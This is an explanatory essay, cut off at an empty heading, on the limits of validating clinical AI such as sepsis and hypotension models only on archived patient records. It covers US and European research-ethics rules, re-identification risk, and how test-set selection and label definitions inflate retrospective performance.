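# Does testing clinical AI only on past patient records settle the ethical questions, and what would prospective trials add?

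## The argument that no patient was treated, so no ethical concern arises

Clinical AI is software that uses patient data to help with care, for example by predicting who will get worse or by recommending a dose. Researchers build and test this software on archives of the detailed electronic records that hospitals keep for their own purposes. In the usual test, the model makes predictions for patients who went home or died years ago, and the researchers compare the predictions with what happened. Many projects end with this test. Their papers often include a short ethics statement, and some authors treat their use of old records as a reason to think the work poses little or no ethical risk.

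Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) make this argument in full in *medDreamer*. Their system recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and ventilator settings for those on breathing machines. In their ethics statement, they first cite approvals from ethics boards, the committees that review research on people (called institutional review boards, or IRBs, in the United States), and then describe the system as an aid to clinicians, who keep the final decision. They go on to argue that because they trained and tested every model on public archives, "no live patient data or clinical trials were involved in the development process", and they credit this approach with "minimising potential risks and maintaining the highest level of transparency and safety".

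Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument more briefly in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They had a language model read discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 to 5, then used the grades to teach a second system what good sepsis treatment looks like. They used only de-identified records (with names and other listed identifiers removed), "without real-time clinical deployment or patient interaction", and they conclude that "the study posed no direct risk to patients". The two papers share a last author, Mengling Feng of the National University of Singapore, so their similarity doesn't show how common the argument is.

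Other researchers who use the same archives claim less. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compares how two models predict death in hospital and writes that the study "did not require Institutional Review Board approval". *ICare-DT* (2026), which presents a forecasting system for intensive care, has an ethics paragraph that covers only who approved which database, who waived consent and which use is exempt from review. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) likewise states that the study needed no additional approval. Readers can check these statements about paperwork, but they have no bearing on whether the software would be good for anyone.

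### The archives

Nearly all of these papers rely on one or both of two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The release used in *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* spans 2008 to 2022 and covers roughly 250,000 patients and 500,000 hospital stays. According to Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, eICU covers more than 200,000 stays by over 139,000 patients in 208 US hospitals during 2014 and 2015. Its data come from a Philips service that lets remote staff help monitor intensive care patients. Pollard and colleagues warn that some units lacked the software link for a given kind of data, so measurements that nurses took may be missing from the database.

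Both databases are public only in a loose sense. According to the MIMIC website, researchers must complete a course in human-subjects research, obtain approval as credentialed users of PhysioNet (the platform that hosts both databases) and sign an agreement. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* limits them to lawful scientific research, and its *Credentialed Health Data License 1.5.0* forbids them to try to identify any person or institution. Since April 2024, the page for *MIMIC-IV* by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2021) has also carried a guideline to treat any model derived from the data as containing sensitive information.

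### How researchers test a model

Before training, researchers split the records into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they withhold until the end so that memorized records can't raise the score. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) splits the records by patient, because someone with several admissions could otherwise appear in both sets. Adu Bonsu used 60% of each database's records for training, 20% for comparing candidate models and 20% for the final test. Machine-learning researchers call the middle portion the "validation" set, while medical researchers use "validation" to mean the whole testing process.

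The most common measure of a prediction model's performance is the AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks four out of five such pairs correctly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every patient's predicted risk would not change it. A treatment policy, a rule for which treatment to give in each patient state, needs a different kind of measure because past records show only the results of the treatments that clinicians chose.

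Tests of clinical AI form a ladder:

- Retrospective validation tests a model on records of patients whose care is already over.
- External validation tests a finished model on records from a hospital or period that played no part in building it.
- A silent trial runs the model on live patients while nobody caring for them sees its output.
- An early live study lets clinicians see the output and act on it, on a small scale, mainly to find safety and usability problems.
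- A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to care with or without the system and compares the results.

Silent trials, early live studies and randomised trials are all prospective, since researchers plan them in advance and run them on patients as they arrive. *medDreamer* has only the most basic level of evaluation. Xu and colleagues built and tested the sepsis part on MIMIC-IV and the ventilator part on eICU, and tested neither part on the other database. Tan and colleagues came closer to external validation by applying their grading of good and bad treatment, unchanged from Boston, to the records of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. But they retrained the treatment policies on the Amsterdam data, so they never tested a finished policy on data from a new hospital.

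### The premises, and what follows from them

Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. The data are public and de-identified.
2. The researchers treated no patient.
3. A study raises ethical concerns only through the privacy or the treatment of its subjects.

Authors state the premises about data and treatment. They leave out the one about subjects, and the argument cannot do without it.

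The premise about data is roughly true of MIMIC-IV and eICU, subject to the qualification about "public" above and another about text. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of diagnostic AI, declines in its ethics statement to release case texts because the story of a rare illness can identify a person even without a name. The premise about treatment is true of these studies. The analysis Xu and colleagues ran in 2025, for example, could not change the care of patients who had left a Boston hospital years earlier.

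The argument assumes that research can raise ethical concerns only about its own subjects, which is false. If a pharmacist compiles a dosing table from old charts, the pharmacist treats nobody and reveals no names, but a wrong entry can still kill someone next year who was never a subject of the work. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) presents a benchmark that uses invented patients, so no real subject's privacy or treatment could be at stake. Yet the main risk described in its ethics section is that people will mistake a good benchmark score for evidence that a model is safe for patient care.

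Readers can draw three different conclusions from a statement like the one in *medDreamer*. One is that the study harmed nobody. That follows for harm from treatment, and the access rules make a breach of privacy unlikely, though they cannot rule it out.

Another claim is that the study needed no ethics review. Whether it did depends on what the rules cover. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) says eICU research is exempt because it is retrospective, involves no direct intervention on patients and has an independent certificate that the risk of re-identification is low. Xu and colleagues instead write that the board of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology approved eICU, while *ICare-DT* describes it as exempt. Either way, a board that lets a study use old records has not judged whether the resulting software would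 help or harm patients.

Testing a system only on past records does not remove every ethical concern about it, and neither team quite claims that it does. Tan and colleagues' phrase "no direct risk" refers to the study, and they write elsewhere in the paper that prospective validation, including a silent deployment, will be necessary to judge safety and clinical impact. Xu and colleagues come closer, because their sentence about the highest level of safety comes right after a description of the system in clinical use, and a hurried reader could take it as a verdict on the system. But they contradict that reading in their appendix, where they write that their measure of success may not capture true clinical utility, and that someone must establish how well the system carries over to other hospitals before real-world use.

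Both ethics statements also include a promise that clinicians will stay in charge. Past patient records can't test whether they will. The clinicians in MIMIC-IV never saw a recommendation from either system, so their records don't show how a tired doctor on a night shift would respond to one.

A paper can explain in a few sentences that it used only existing patient data without implying that it raises no ethical concerns. The ethics statement in *Ranking-PE* (2026), a paper on models that read clinical images and text, says board approval was not applicable because the study used existing MIMIC-IV data. It also says that nothing in the paper is validated for clinical use and that independent prospective validation must come before any deployment. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), on predicting death in heart failure, describes its de-identified data and acknowledges that predicting who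 will die raises its own ethical considerations.

### The best case for the argument

The case for developing these systems on past records is stronger than it appears from the papers' ethics statements. Both systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program normally tries an action, sees the result and adjusts. This is harmless in a video game, but in intensive care it would mean giving septic patients doses that nobody has reason to think are right, in order to find out what happens. Xu and colleagues rule this out because "experimentation on real patients is not an option", and they train their system on old records instead. Given that choice, any ethics board would choose the records. Using records also lets researchers discover that a method fails without harming patients. When Xu and colleagues ran rival methods on the sepsis data, one scored so badly that they judged it had learned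 nothing meaningful about how patients change.

The researchers also do not deploy the software. Before it reaches patients, a hospital must decide to adopt it, and the hospital, the clinicians who would use it and, in many cases, a regulator can each demand more evidence. On this view, researchers who publish a method owe their readers an accurate account of what they tested, and whoever decides to use the method is responsible for the ethics of using it.

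Most of this is right, but it supports less than it seems to. The case for working offline is a comparison between two places to begin, and it gives no reason to think that records are a good enough place to stop. Consider, too, why nobody would let the program experiment in a hospital: it might recommend something that kills people. That danger belongs to the system, and a high score on archived patients reduces it only so far as the score predicts what would happen to new ones. The reason for staying offline is therefore itself an ethical concern about the system, and it is still there when the offline test is over. (It is also too strong to call experiments on patients "not an option". Randomised trials are experiments on patients, with consent procedures and safety monitoring. Unsupervised trial and error is the thing that nobody could defend.)

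Researchers can leave the ethics of use to others as long as their paper's claims stay close to its evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that their results demonstrate "potential as a reliable clinical decision support system". For ventilated patients, they report an estimated death rate of 12.44% under their policy, against 18.27% under the clinicians. Somebody choosing software for a hospital will read those numbers as a forecast about patients, so it is hard for researchers who publish them to leave questions about patients to others.

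### How machine-learning authors have written about consequences

Short, reassuring ethics statements have also appeared outside medicine. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analyzed 300 of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors listed only benefits, and some denied that their work could have any negative effect. Privacy came up in 19% of the statements. In 9%, authors argued that theoretical work has no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. This resembles the argument that studies of old patient records raise no ethical concern, because in both cases researchers infer that their work is harmless from the kind of research it is.

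*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covered all 1,898 papers with cruder tools. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers in effect opted out. Synonyms for "positive" outnumbered synonyms for "negative", 4.6 to 3.6 per statement, though a word count misses anything that authors imply. Statements in the 12 health papers were longer than most, averaging 265 words. Ashurst and colleagues partly blame the conference, which gave little guidance and few incentives to engage deeply. This lends some support to the worry that requiring ethical reflection in every methods paper produces boilerplate.

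NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. The current version, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), includes a question on broader impacts, where authors should point out any direct path from their work to negative applications, and a separate question on ethics board approval. *Generating Multi-Table Time Series EHR from Latent Space with Minimal Preprocessing* (2025), a paper on producing artificial health records, answers the approval question by stating that the study used de-identified public data, "requiring no IRB approval". That answer settles the approval question but still leaves the one on broader impacts to be answered.

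## What research ethics rules cover when records are de-identified

American researchers who write that a study needed no ethics approval are usually applying the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people. It dates from 1991 and governs research that federal agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A company that builds a model with its own money and data may fall outside the policy.

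### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule protects "human subjects", so whether it covers a study depends largely on how it defines that term. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates "identifiable private information". The rule gives a medical record as an example of private information. A record is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, whose it is.

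A researcher who downloads MIMIC-IV never meets the patients, can't readily work out who they were from the de-identified records, and has signed an agreement not to try. Under the rule, this study has no human subjects. The definition also covers only living people, so patients whose deaths in the hospital are used to train a mortality model would not be human subjects even if their names were still on the records.

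Under guidance that HHS issued in 2018, the first question is whether an activity is research, and the second is whether that research involves human subjects. Only if it does should anyone ask whether it is exempt. Many researchers who describe their work on public archives as "exempt" probably never needed an exemption, because the rule did not apply to their work.

Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key. Under the same guidance, HHS does not consider a study of those records to involve human subjects if the hospital and the researchers have a data use agreement that the researchers will never get the key while the patients are alive. No ethics board has to approve the agreement. If a researcher later learns who a patient is, the study can become human subjects research. HHS also recommends that institutions not let investigators decide for themselves that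 their work falls outside the rule.

### What an exemption decides

Some studies of old records do involve human subjects, for instance when a hospital researcher opens named charts and copies out only the laboratory values. The exemption at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4) exists for such cases. It covers secondary research, meaning the reuse of information that someone collected for another purpose, and a study qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

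- The identifiable information is publicly available.
- The researcher records the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, doesn't contact the patients and won't re-identify them.
- HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already regulates the researcher's use of the information.
- A federal agency runs or commissions the research, using information that the government collected for other reasons, under federal privacy laws.

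These conditions all concern where the information came from and how researchers handle it, not what they are building. If two teams each download the same archive to train a sepsis model, their studies get the same classification for the same reasons, even if one model would find sick patients hours earlier and the other, because of a coding error, ranks the sickest patients lowest.

A full review might not catch the faulty model either. Before approving a study, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge that may result. But under 46.111(a)(2), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" as research risks it is responsible for. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. An older federal guidebook for boards, hosted by the LSU Law Center,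 gives two other examples: research on memory that helps advertisers encourage harmful purchases, and research linking race or gender to intelligence.

These examples suggest that the clause has a sensible purpose. Without it, a few people at one university could block a study because they disliked what society might do with the results. A board could also decide that a sepsis model's effect on next year's patients isn't "long-range" at all, since it is much less remote than a change in public policy. In practice, though, an exemption is not a judgment about a system's later effects, and a board that reviewed the study in full would have grounds not to consider them.

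Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research oversight, thinks this leaves out the most important risks. In PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), she accepts that the risk to people in a training set is usually thought to be rather low, but argues that the serious harms fall on the people the finished system is used on. Yet boards may count the promise of new knowledge as a benefit without counting careless or biased uses of that knowledge as risks.

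Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford traced the problem to the regulations' definitions. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), written while the government was revising the Common Rule, they objected that the proposed revision would leave most data science outside the regulations, particularly when it used public datasets. In *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) summarize them as arguing that data science is often research about humans without being human-subjects research, so the exemption for public data depends on an outdated assumption, roughly that researchers can do little new harm with information that is already available. That assumption is less plausible when researchers can combine datasets, or turn a hospital's archive into software that ranks patients in other hospitals, than it was when they read files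 one at a time.

### The federal advisory committee's opinion

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) advised the US health secretary on these rules until 2025. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, which it approved in October 2022, the committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

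Their main reason is that regulators wrote the exemptions before AI and very large datasets were common, and researchers now rely on them for work that nobody had in mind. The members do not call the current approach wrong. In July 2022, they approved an earlier version, which HHS still hosts, that described the exemption as "particularly problematic" for supposedly de-identified medical records. They dropped that phrase from the October text and wrote instead that an exemption can leave people unprotected from foreseeable harm or unaware of how others will use their information.

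The committee agrees with Hurley that the weighing of risks and benefits is one-sided, and adds that the most important harms of AI research fall on groups. It expects most boards to read the clause on long-range effects as ruling out any protection against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. The boards' reading matters more than a lawyer's because boards make the decisions.

Review boards may not be the right bodies to forecast the effects of software. In *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020) consider it unclear whether these boards should oversee big data research at all. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey in which staff at 59 American boards disagreed about which studies of social computing need review and said they lacked technical expertise. SACHRP itself thought that many foreseeable harms extend well beyond any single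 institution and that the federal government could address them better. It warned that leaving them to each institution would create inconsistent protections.

The federal government has since reduced its capacity to do this. According to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page, the committee ended on March 31, 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees ethics boards, shrank to about 10 staff that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength.

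### Whether FDA rules reach further

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosis or treatment, and has its own rules on research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) concludes from these rules, in its guidance page *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, that some AI research needs board review even if all the data are de-identified. (The title follows an executive order under which federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI.) NIH gives the example of using machine learning on human data to detect people who might develop a disease, which needs review "even during the model training stage". NIH says this is because FDA regulations don't distinguish identifiable from de-identified data, and treat the data as a human subject, as they do biological specimens.

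If NIH is right, some authors were wrong to think their sepsis models needed no review. The FDA's regulations support part of this reading. They define a human subject as someone who takes part in research as a recipient of the product under test or as a control, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. The device rules, in the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, extend the term "subject" to a person on whose specimen a device is used. Neither definition depends on whether anyone can identify the person. The FDA also has no counterpart to the Common Rule's exemption for old records. Its exemptions from board review cover emergency use of a product, taste tests of food, and certain studies that began before July 27, 1981.

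However, neither definition mentions data or records. The FDA's closest statement is a 2021 letter to makers of diagnostic tests, *Studies Using Leftover, Deidentified Human Specimens Require IRB Review*, which concerns blood and tissue. Extending its position to records would be natural enough, since a model processes a patient's record much as a laboratory test processes a sample. SACHRP made a similar recommendation about what the rules should require. It held that developing an AI tool for wider use is no different from developing a diagnostic test and should get the same degree of oversight.

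Institutions describe the rules differently. Slides hosted by SUNY Downstate state, as NIH does, that FDA regulations count even de-identified data as a human subject. Northwestern University's *Guidance on Use of Investigational Medical Devices in Human Subjects Research* applies the rules to studies of a device in subjects, healthy controls or human specimens, and does not mention data.

NIH's example also leaves out a condition about purpose. Under the FDA's rules for ethics boards, an experiment is a "clinical investigation" only if the law requires researchers to submit it to the FDA beforehand, or if they intend to give the FDA the results, or keep them for its inspection, as part of an application. A company that tests a model on MIMIC-IV to support an application to sell it meets this condition. If records count in the way that specimens do, the company needs ethics board review,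 but an academic who runs the same test for a paper may not.

More recent guidance doesn't settle whether a board must review the training of a new model. FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) lists training AI devices among the possible uses of routinely collected health data. It adds that analyses of existing data about marketed devices would generally not be subject to the investigational device rules, which govern when researchers may use an unapproved device in a study. Because the passage concerns those rules and marketed devices, it doesn't directly answer the question about board review of new models. That question will probably come up more often. *Awash in Data* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the FDA no longer always requires identifiable source data for certain device submissions, which makes large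 de-identified datasets more useful to manufacturers.

NIH's reading is best understood as a cautious extension of what the FDA has written. Researchers under NIH's board have good reason to follow it, and so does anyone who hopes to market a model, because the FDA may refuse to consider results from a clinical investigation that no board reviewed. Review at the training stage would still not be a judgment about future patients, because the FDA's regulations, as Hurley notes, contain the same instruction about long-range effects as the Common Rule.

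### Re-identification and memorization

Removing names from records does not completely protect the people in them. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Hospital archives such as MIMIC-IV contain fewer demographic details, so the figure does not apply to them directly. But they contain long sequences of diagnoses and test results, and someone who knows part of a patient's history could use it to search for the rest.

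The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, with help from experts on re-identification. In 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) called such a re-examination overdue. It was concerned that researchers' implicit promise to patients that nobody will connect the data to them gets harder to keep as more datasets become available to combine.

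A model trained on the records could also leak patient information by reproducing parts of its training data. This is presumably why PhysioNet asks users to treat models derived from MIMIC-IV as sensitive. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained language models on hospital notes to which they had added made-up patient names, then tried to recover which conditions went with which names. Simple probing methods failed to do this in any meaningful way, but the team warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed.

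Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, developed tests for memorization in models trained on structured records, which consist of coded diagnoses, drugs and measurements. The main difficulty is distinguishing memorization from good guessing. If a model is given the start of an elderly diabetic's record and predicts high blood pressure, it may only have learned that the two often occur together. If it produces a rare diagnosis that nothing in the prompt suggests, memorization is a better explanation. The tests examine both the records a model generates and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each patient. The team tried the tests on a public model.

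The danger depends heavily on how much an attacker must already know. An attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen of a patient's blood tests to extract one more fact gains little, and must already have had access to the chart. The danger would be much greater if age, sex and one diagnosis were enough, particularly for patients with rare or stigmatized conditions. Neither study can rule out leaks from other models, which may be larger or trained differently.

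### Consent and harm to groups

Patients usually haven't agreed to have their archived records used for research. SACHRP points out that they gave the information in order to get care, so they had no real opportunity to refuse. The committee thought that even if such AI research came under full review, boards would very likely waive consent because the work would be impracticable without a waiver. There is also a scientific argument for waivers. A hospital can't reach every patient from the past decade, and those who answered would differ from those who had moved, died or stopped trusting the hospital. A model trained only on the people who agreed might work less well for the others.

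Patients may still object to the use of their records even when a board can waive consent. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of Twitter users in which 61.2% did not know that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought that researchers should not do so without permission. Hospital patients might answer differently, perhaps with more sympathy for medical research or more concern about their records. Pennekamp and colleagues' own paper is about research on the source files behind scientific preprints, and it concludes that public availability should be the starting point for ethical reasoning.

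De-identification protects groups even less than individuals. SACHRP gives the example of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona whose members gave blood samples to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration findings contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Removing every donor's name would not have addressed the objection, because the findings concerned the tribe as a whole. *If you build it, they will come* (2016), an article on unintended uses of health data, makes the related point that an approach to privacy based on consent and de-identification focuses on the individual, while the information also has implications for relatives and ethnic groups.

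Clinical software can harm a group without revealing anything about it. Hurley describes an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers used past spending on health care as a measure of medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had spent less because they had less access to care. It harmed patients whom it scored, whether or not their records had been used to build it.

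### The case for sharing

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, reviewed the literature on re-identification of patients in public datasets and argued that imperfect anonymization does not justify restricting sharing. They believe restrictions would slow progress and deprive patients of future treatments and software, with the greatest harm in poorer countries, whose patients are already missing from most databases. Leo Anthony Celi, a co-author, helps lead the group that maintains MIMIC, so he has both long experience with the question and a stake in it.

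Shared archives also let outsiders check claims about clinical AI. If every hospital kept its data private, nobody else could rerun an analysis or discover that a model fails on a particular group. The two sides also agree about privacy more than one might expect, since SACHRP thought that even AI studies that require review would probably count as minimal risk.

Few re-identifications are known, which is somewhat reassuring, but someone who identifies a patient for profit or out of curiosity has little reason to announce it, and the patient may never find out. The argument for sharing data through archives that require training and signed agreements is still strong. It addresses concerns about privacy much better than concerns about harm to groups, since people with better access to data can still choose a bad measure of medical need.

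### Europe and the Declaration of Helsinki

EU data protection law defines identifiability more broadly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, data are personal if the researcher or anyone else could identify a person by means that they are reasonably likely to use. Coded records therefore generally remain personal data for whoever holds the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same records need not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, which brings the European position closer to the American one. Researchers can use identifiable health data without consent if EU or national law allows it and they adopt suitable safeguards. Such laws do not prevent the release of intensive care archives, such as the Amsterdam one that Tan and colleagues used. The European Health Data Space regulation, whose main rules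 on secondary use are due to apply from March 2029, will also give patients a right to opt out.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, isn't law, but it is stricter about process. The 2024 version calls for consent to the foreseeable secondary use of "identifiable or re-identifiable data". If getting consent isn't practicable, researchers may proceed only after an ethics committee has approved the study. The declaration also calls for a committee to approve the creation of research databases and monitor their continued use, so a one-time decision to release an archive would not be enough.

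The Declaration treats later effects similarly to the Common Rule. It requires researchers, before a study begins, to compare the predictable risks to the individuals and groups involved with the foreseeable benefits to them and to others who have the condition. Future patients with sepsis therefore count as people who might benefit from a study of old records, but the Declaration does not list them among the people the study might put at risk.

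## Why a prediction model can score well on old records and poorly on new patients

A study of old records can benefit future patients only if the model is about as accurate for them as it was for the patients in the archive. A retrospective test can be misleading about this even if the researchers calculate everything correctly. They already know what happened to each patient when they choose whom to include, decide who had the condition, set the time of each prediction, handle missing measurements and calculate a score, but clinicians on a ward have to act before they know the outcome.

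### Choosing the patients

A hypothetical sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Sepsis is uncommon, so the developers built a test set of 1,000 old records in which half the patients had it. The alert flags 400 of the 500 patients with sepsis and 50 of the 500 without. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, is 400 out of 450, or 89%.

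A hospital then turns the alert on in wards where 5% of patients have sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 40 of the 50 with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without. The positive predictive value is now 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but there are far more patients without sepsis who can set off a false alarm. If prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, then:

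Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The AUROC would be the same in both settings because it doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) points out that a clinic therefore can't use an AUROC from a sample with an artificial mix of sick and healthy people to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Developers can easily correct this problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity, since any hospital can put its own prevalence into the formula.

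The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new patients, and they may not if the patients without sepsis are of a different kind. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert from the company whose record software many American hospitals use. Across 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, the AUROC was 0.89. But about two thirds of the visits were emergency visits that didn't lead to admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The higher figure depends heavily on ranking people with minor complaints below people with sepsis, which doctors can mostly do without software.

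### A selection problem in a commercial monitor

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, analyzes a surgical patient's arterial pressure and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that it will soon fall too low. Its developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. In their external validation, the AUROC for predictions five minutes ahead was 0.95.

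Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argue that this result is due in large part to how the developers chose their data. For patients who became hypotensive, the developers used the reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes beforehand, whatever it was. For the comparison group, they used the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75. Every reading below 75 in the dataset therefore came before an episode of hypotension, and a rule that sounded an alarm at any pressure below 75 would have given no false alarms. In a real operation, a patient's pressure can stay at 72 for half an hour and then recover, so the same rule would give false alarms.

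Because the algorithm is secret, Enevoldsen and Vistisen couldn't check how far it relies on the current blood pressure. To support their argument, they ran a simulation in which removing low readings from the comparison group made ordinary blood pressure look like a much better predictor than it was. They also found signs of the same problem in most of the eight later validation studies they knew of. One study that avoided it reported an AUROC of 0.77, though from only 77 episodes of hypotension. The only study that compared the index with the current pressure found the index clearly better, at 0.93 against 0.81, but didn't describe its data selection fully enough to rule out the same bias. In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (2024), Davies, Jian and colleagues, some of whom are Edwards employees, acknowledge that the original validation left out a "grey zone"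 of readings and that tests should reflect real-world use.

Later comparisons suggest that a simple blood pressure alarm does about as well as the index. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, replayed data from 91 operations. The index's pop-up warning had a positive predictive value of 56%, compared with 20% to 32% for alarms set at mean arterial pressures between 70 and 75 mmHg. But the pop-up appears only after the score has been high for 40 seconds, and when Rellum and colleagues added the same delay to the pressure alarm, the difference largely disappeared. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, a study of 100 patients, also found the two approaches comparable.

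The index may still help patients even if its developers overstated its accuracy. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a randomised trial of 99 patients, the group treated with the index had less hypotension but more high blood pressure than the control group. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a pilot trial of 214 patients that found no reduction in hypotension, possibly because anesthesiologists didn't follow the alerts. In a lung surgery trial of 150 patients, summarized in *Year in Review 2025*, the index reduced hypotension but not kidney injury, which affected 5 of 75 patients treated with the index and 3 of 71 treated without it. That trial was too small to detect a modest effect on kidneys. The trials also compared the index plus a treatment protocol with usual care, so they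 can't show whether the same protocol would have worked as well with an ordinary blood pressure alarm.

### Deciding who had the condition

To score a model, researchers need a label showing whether each patient had the condition and, for a warning system, when it began. Hospital records rarely contain a reliable answer for sepsis, so researchers infer it from other entries. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used the Sepsis-3 definition, the usual one in research. It counted a patient as septic if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened by a set amount at around the same time.

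Under this label, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated counts as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the test records a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out sepsis cases that were never treated, and these are the patients an alert could help most.

The choice among reasonable definitions of sepsis also changes the result. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three definitions. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 visits counted as sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under a definition that the US government uses for public health surveillance, 3,881 visits counted and the AUROC was 0.85. Under a third, based on the rules for hospital quality reporting, 2,366 visits counted and the AUROC was 0.94. The quality-reporting definition gave the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3,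 at 7% compared with 11%, when the researchers set the alert to balance sensitivity and specificity.

Labels can also put the start of an illness too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts the label four hours ahead would seem to give early warning in a retrospective test, but its alert would come three hours after the clinicians' average time. The clinicians were reading summaries of selected cases, so they may have suspected sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

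Sometimes the label measures something different from what the users care about, as with the algorithm that used spending to measure medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for nearly 50,000 primary care patients at one academic hospital and found that it predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test against its own label would have shown little wrong. They detected the bias against Black patients because they also had data on the patients' health. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and spending, the bias fell by 84%. More records wouldn't have revealed the problem unless someone had asked whether spending was the right thing to predict.

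### Fixing the time of prediction

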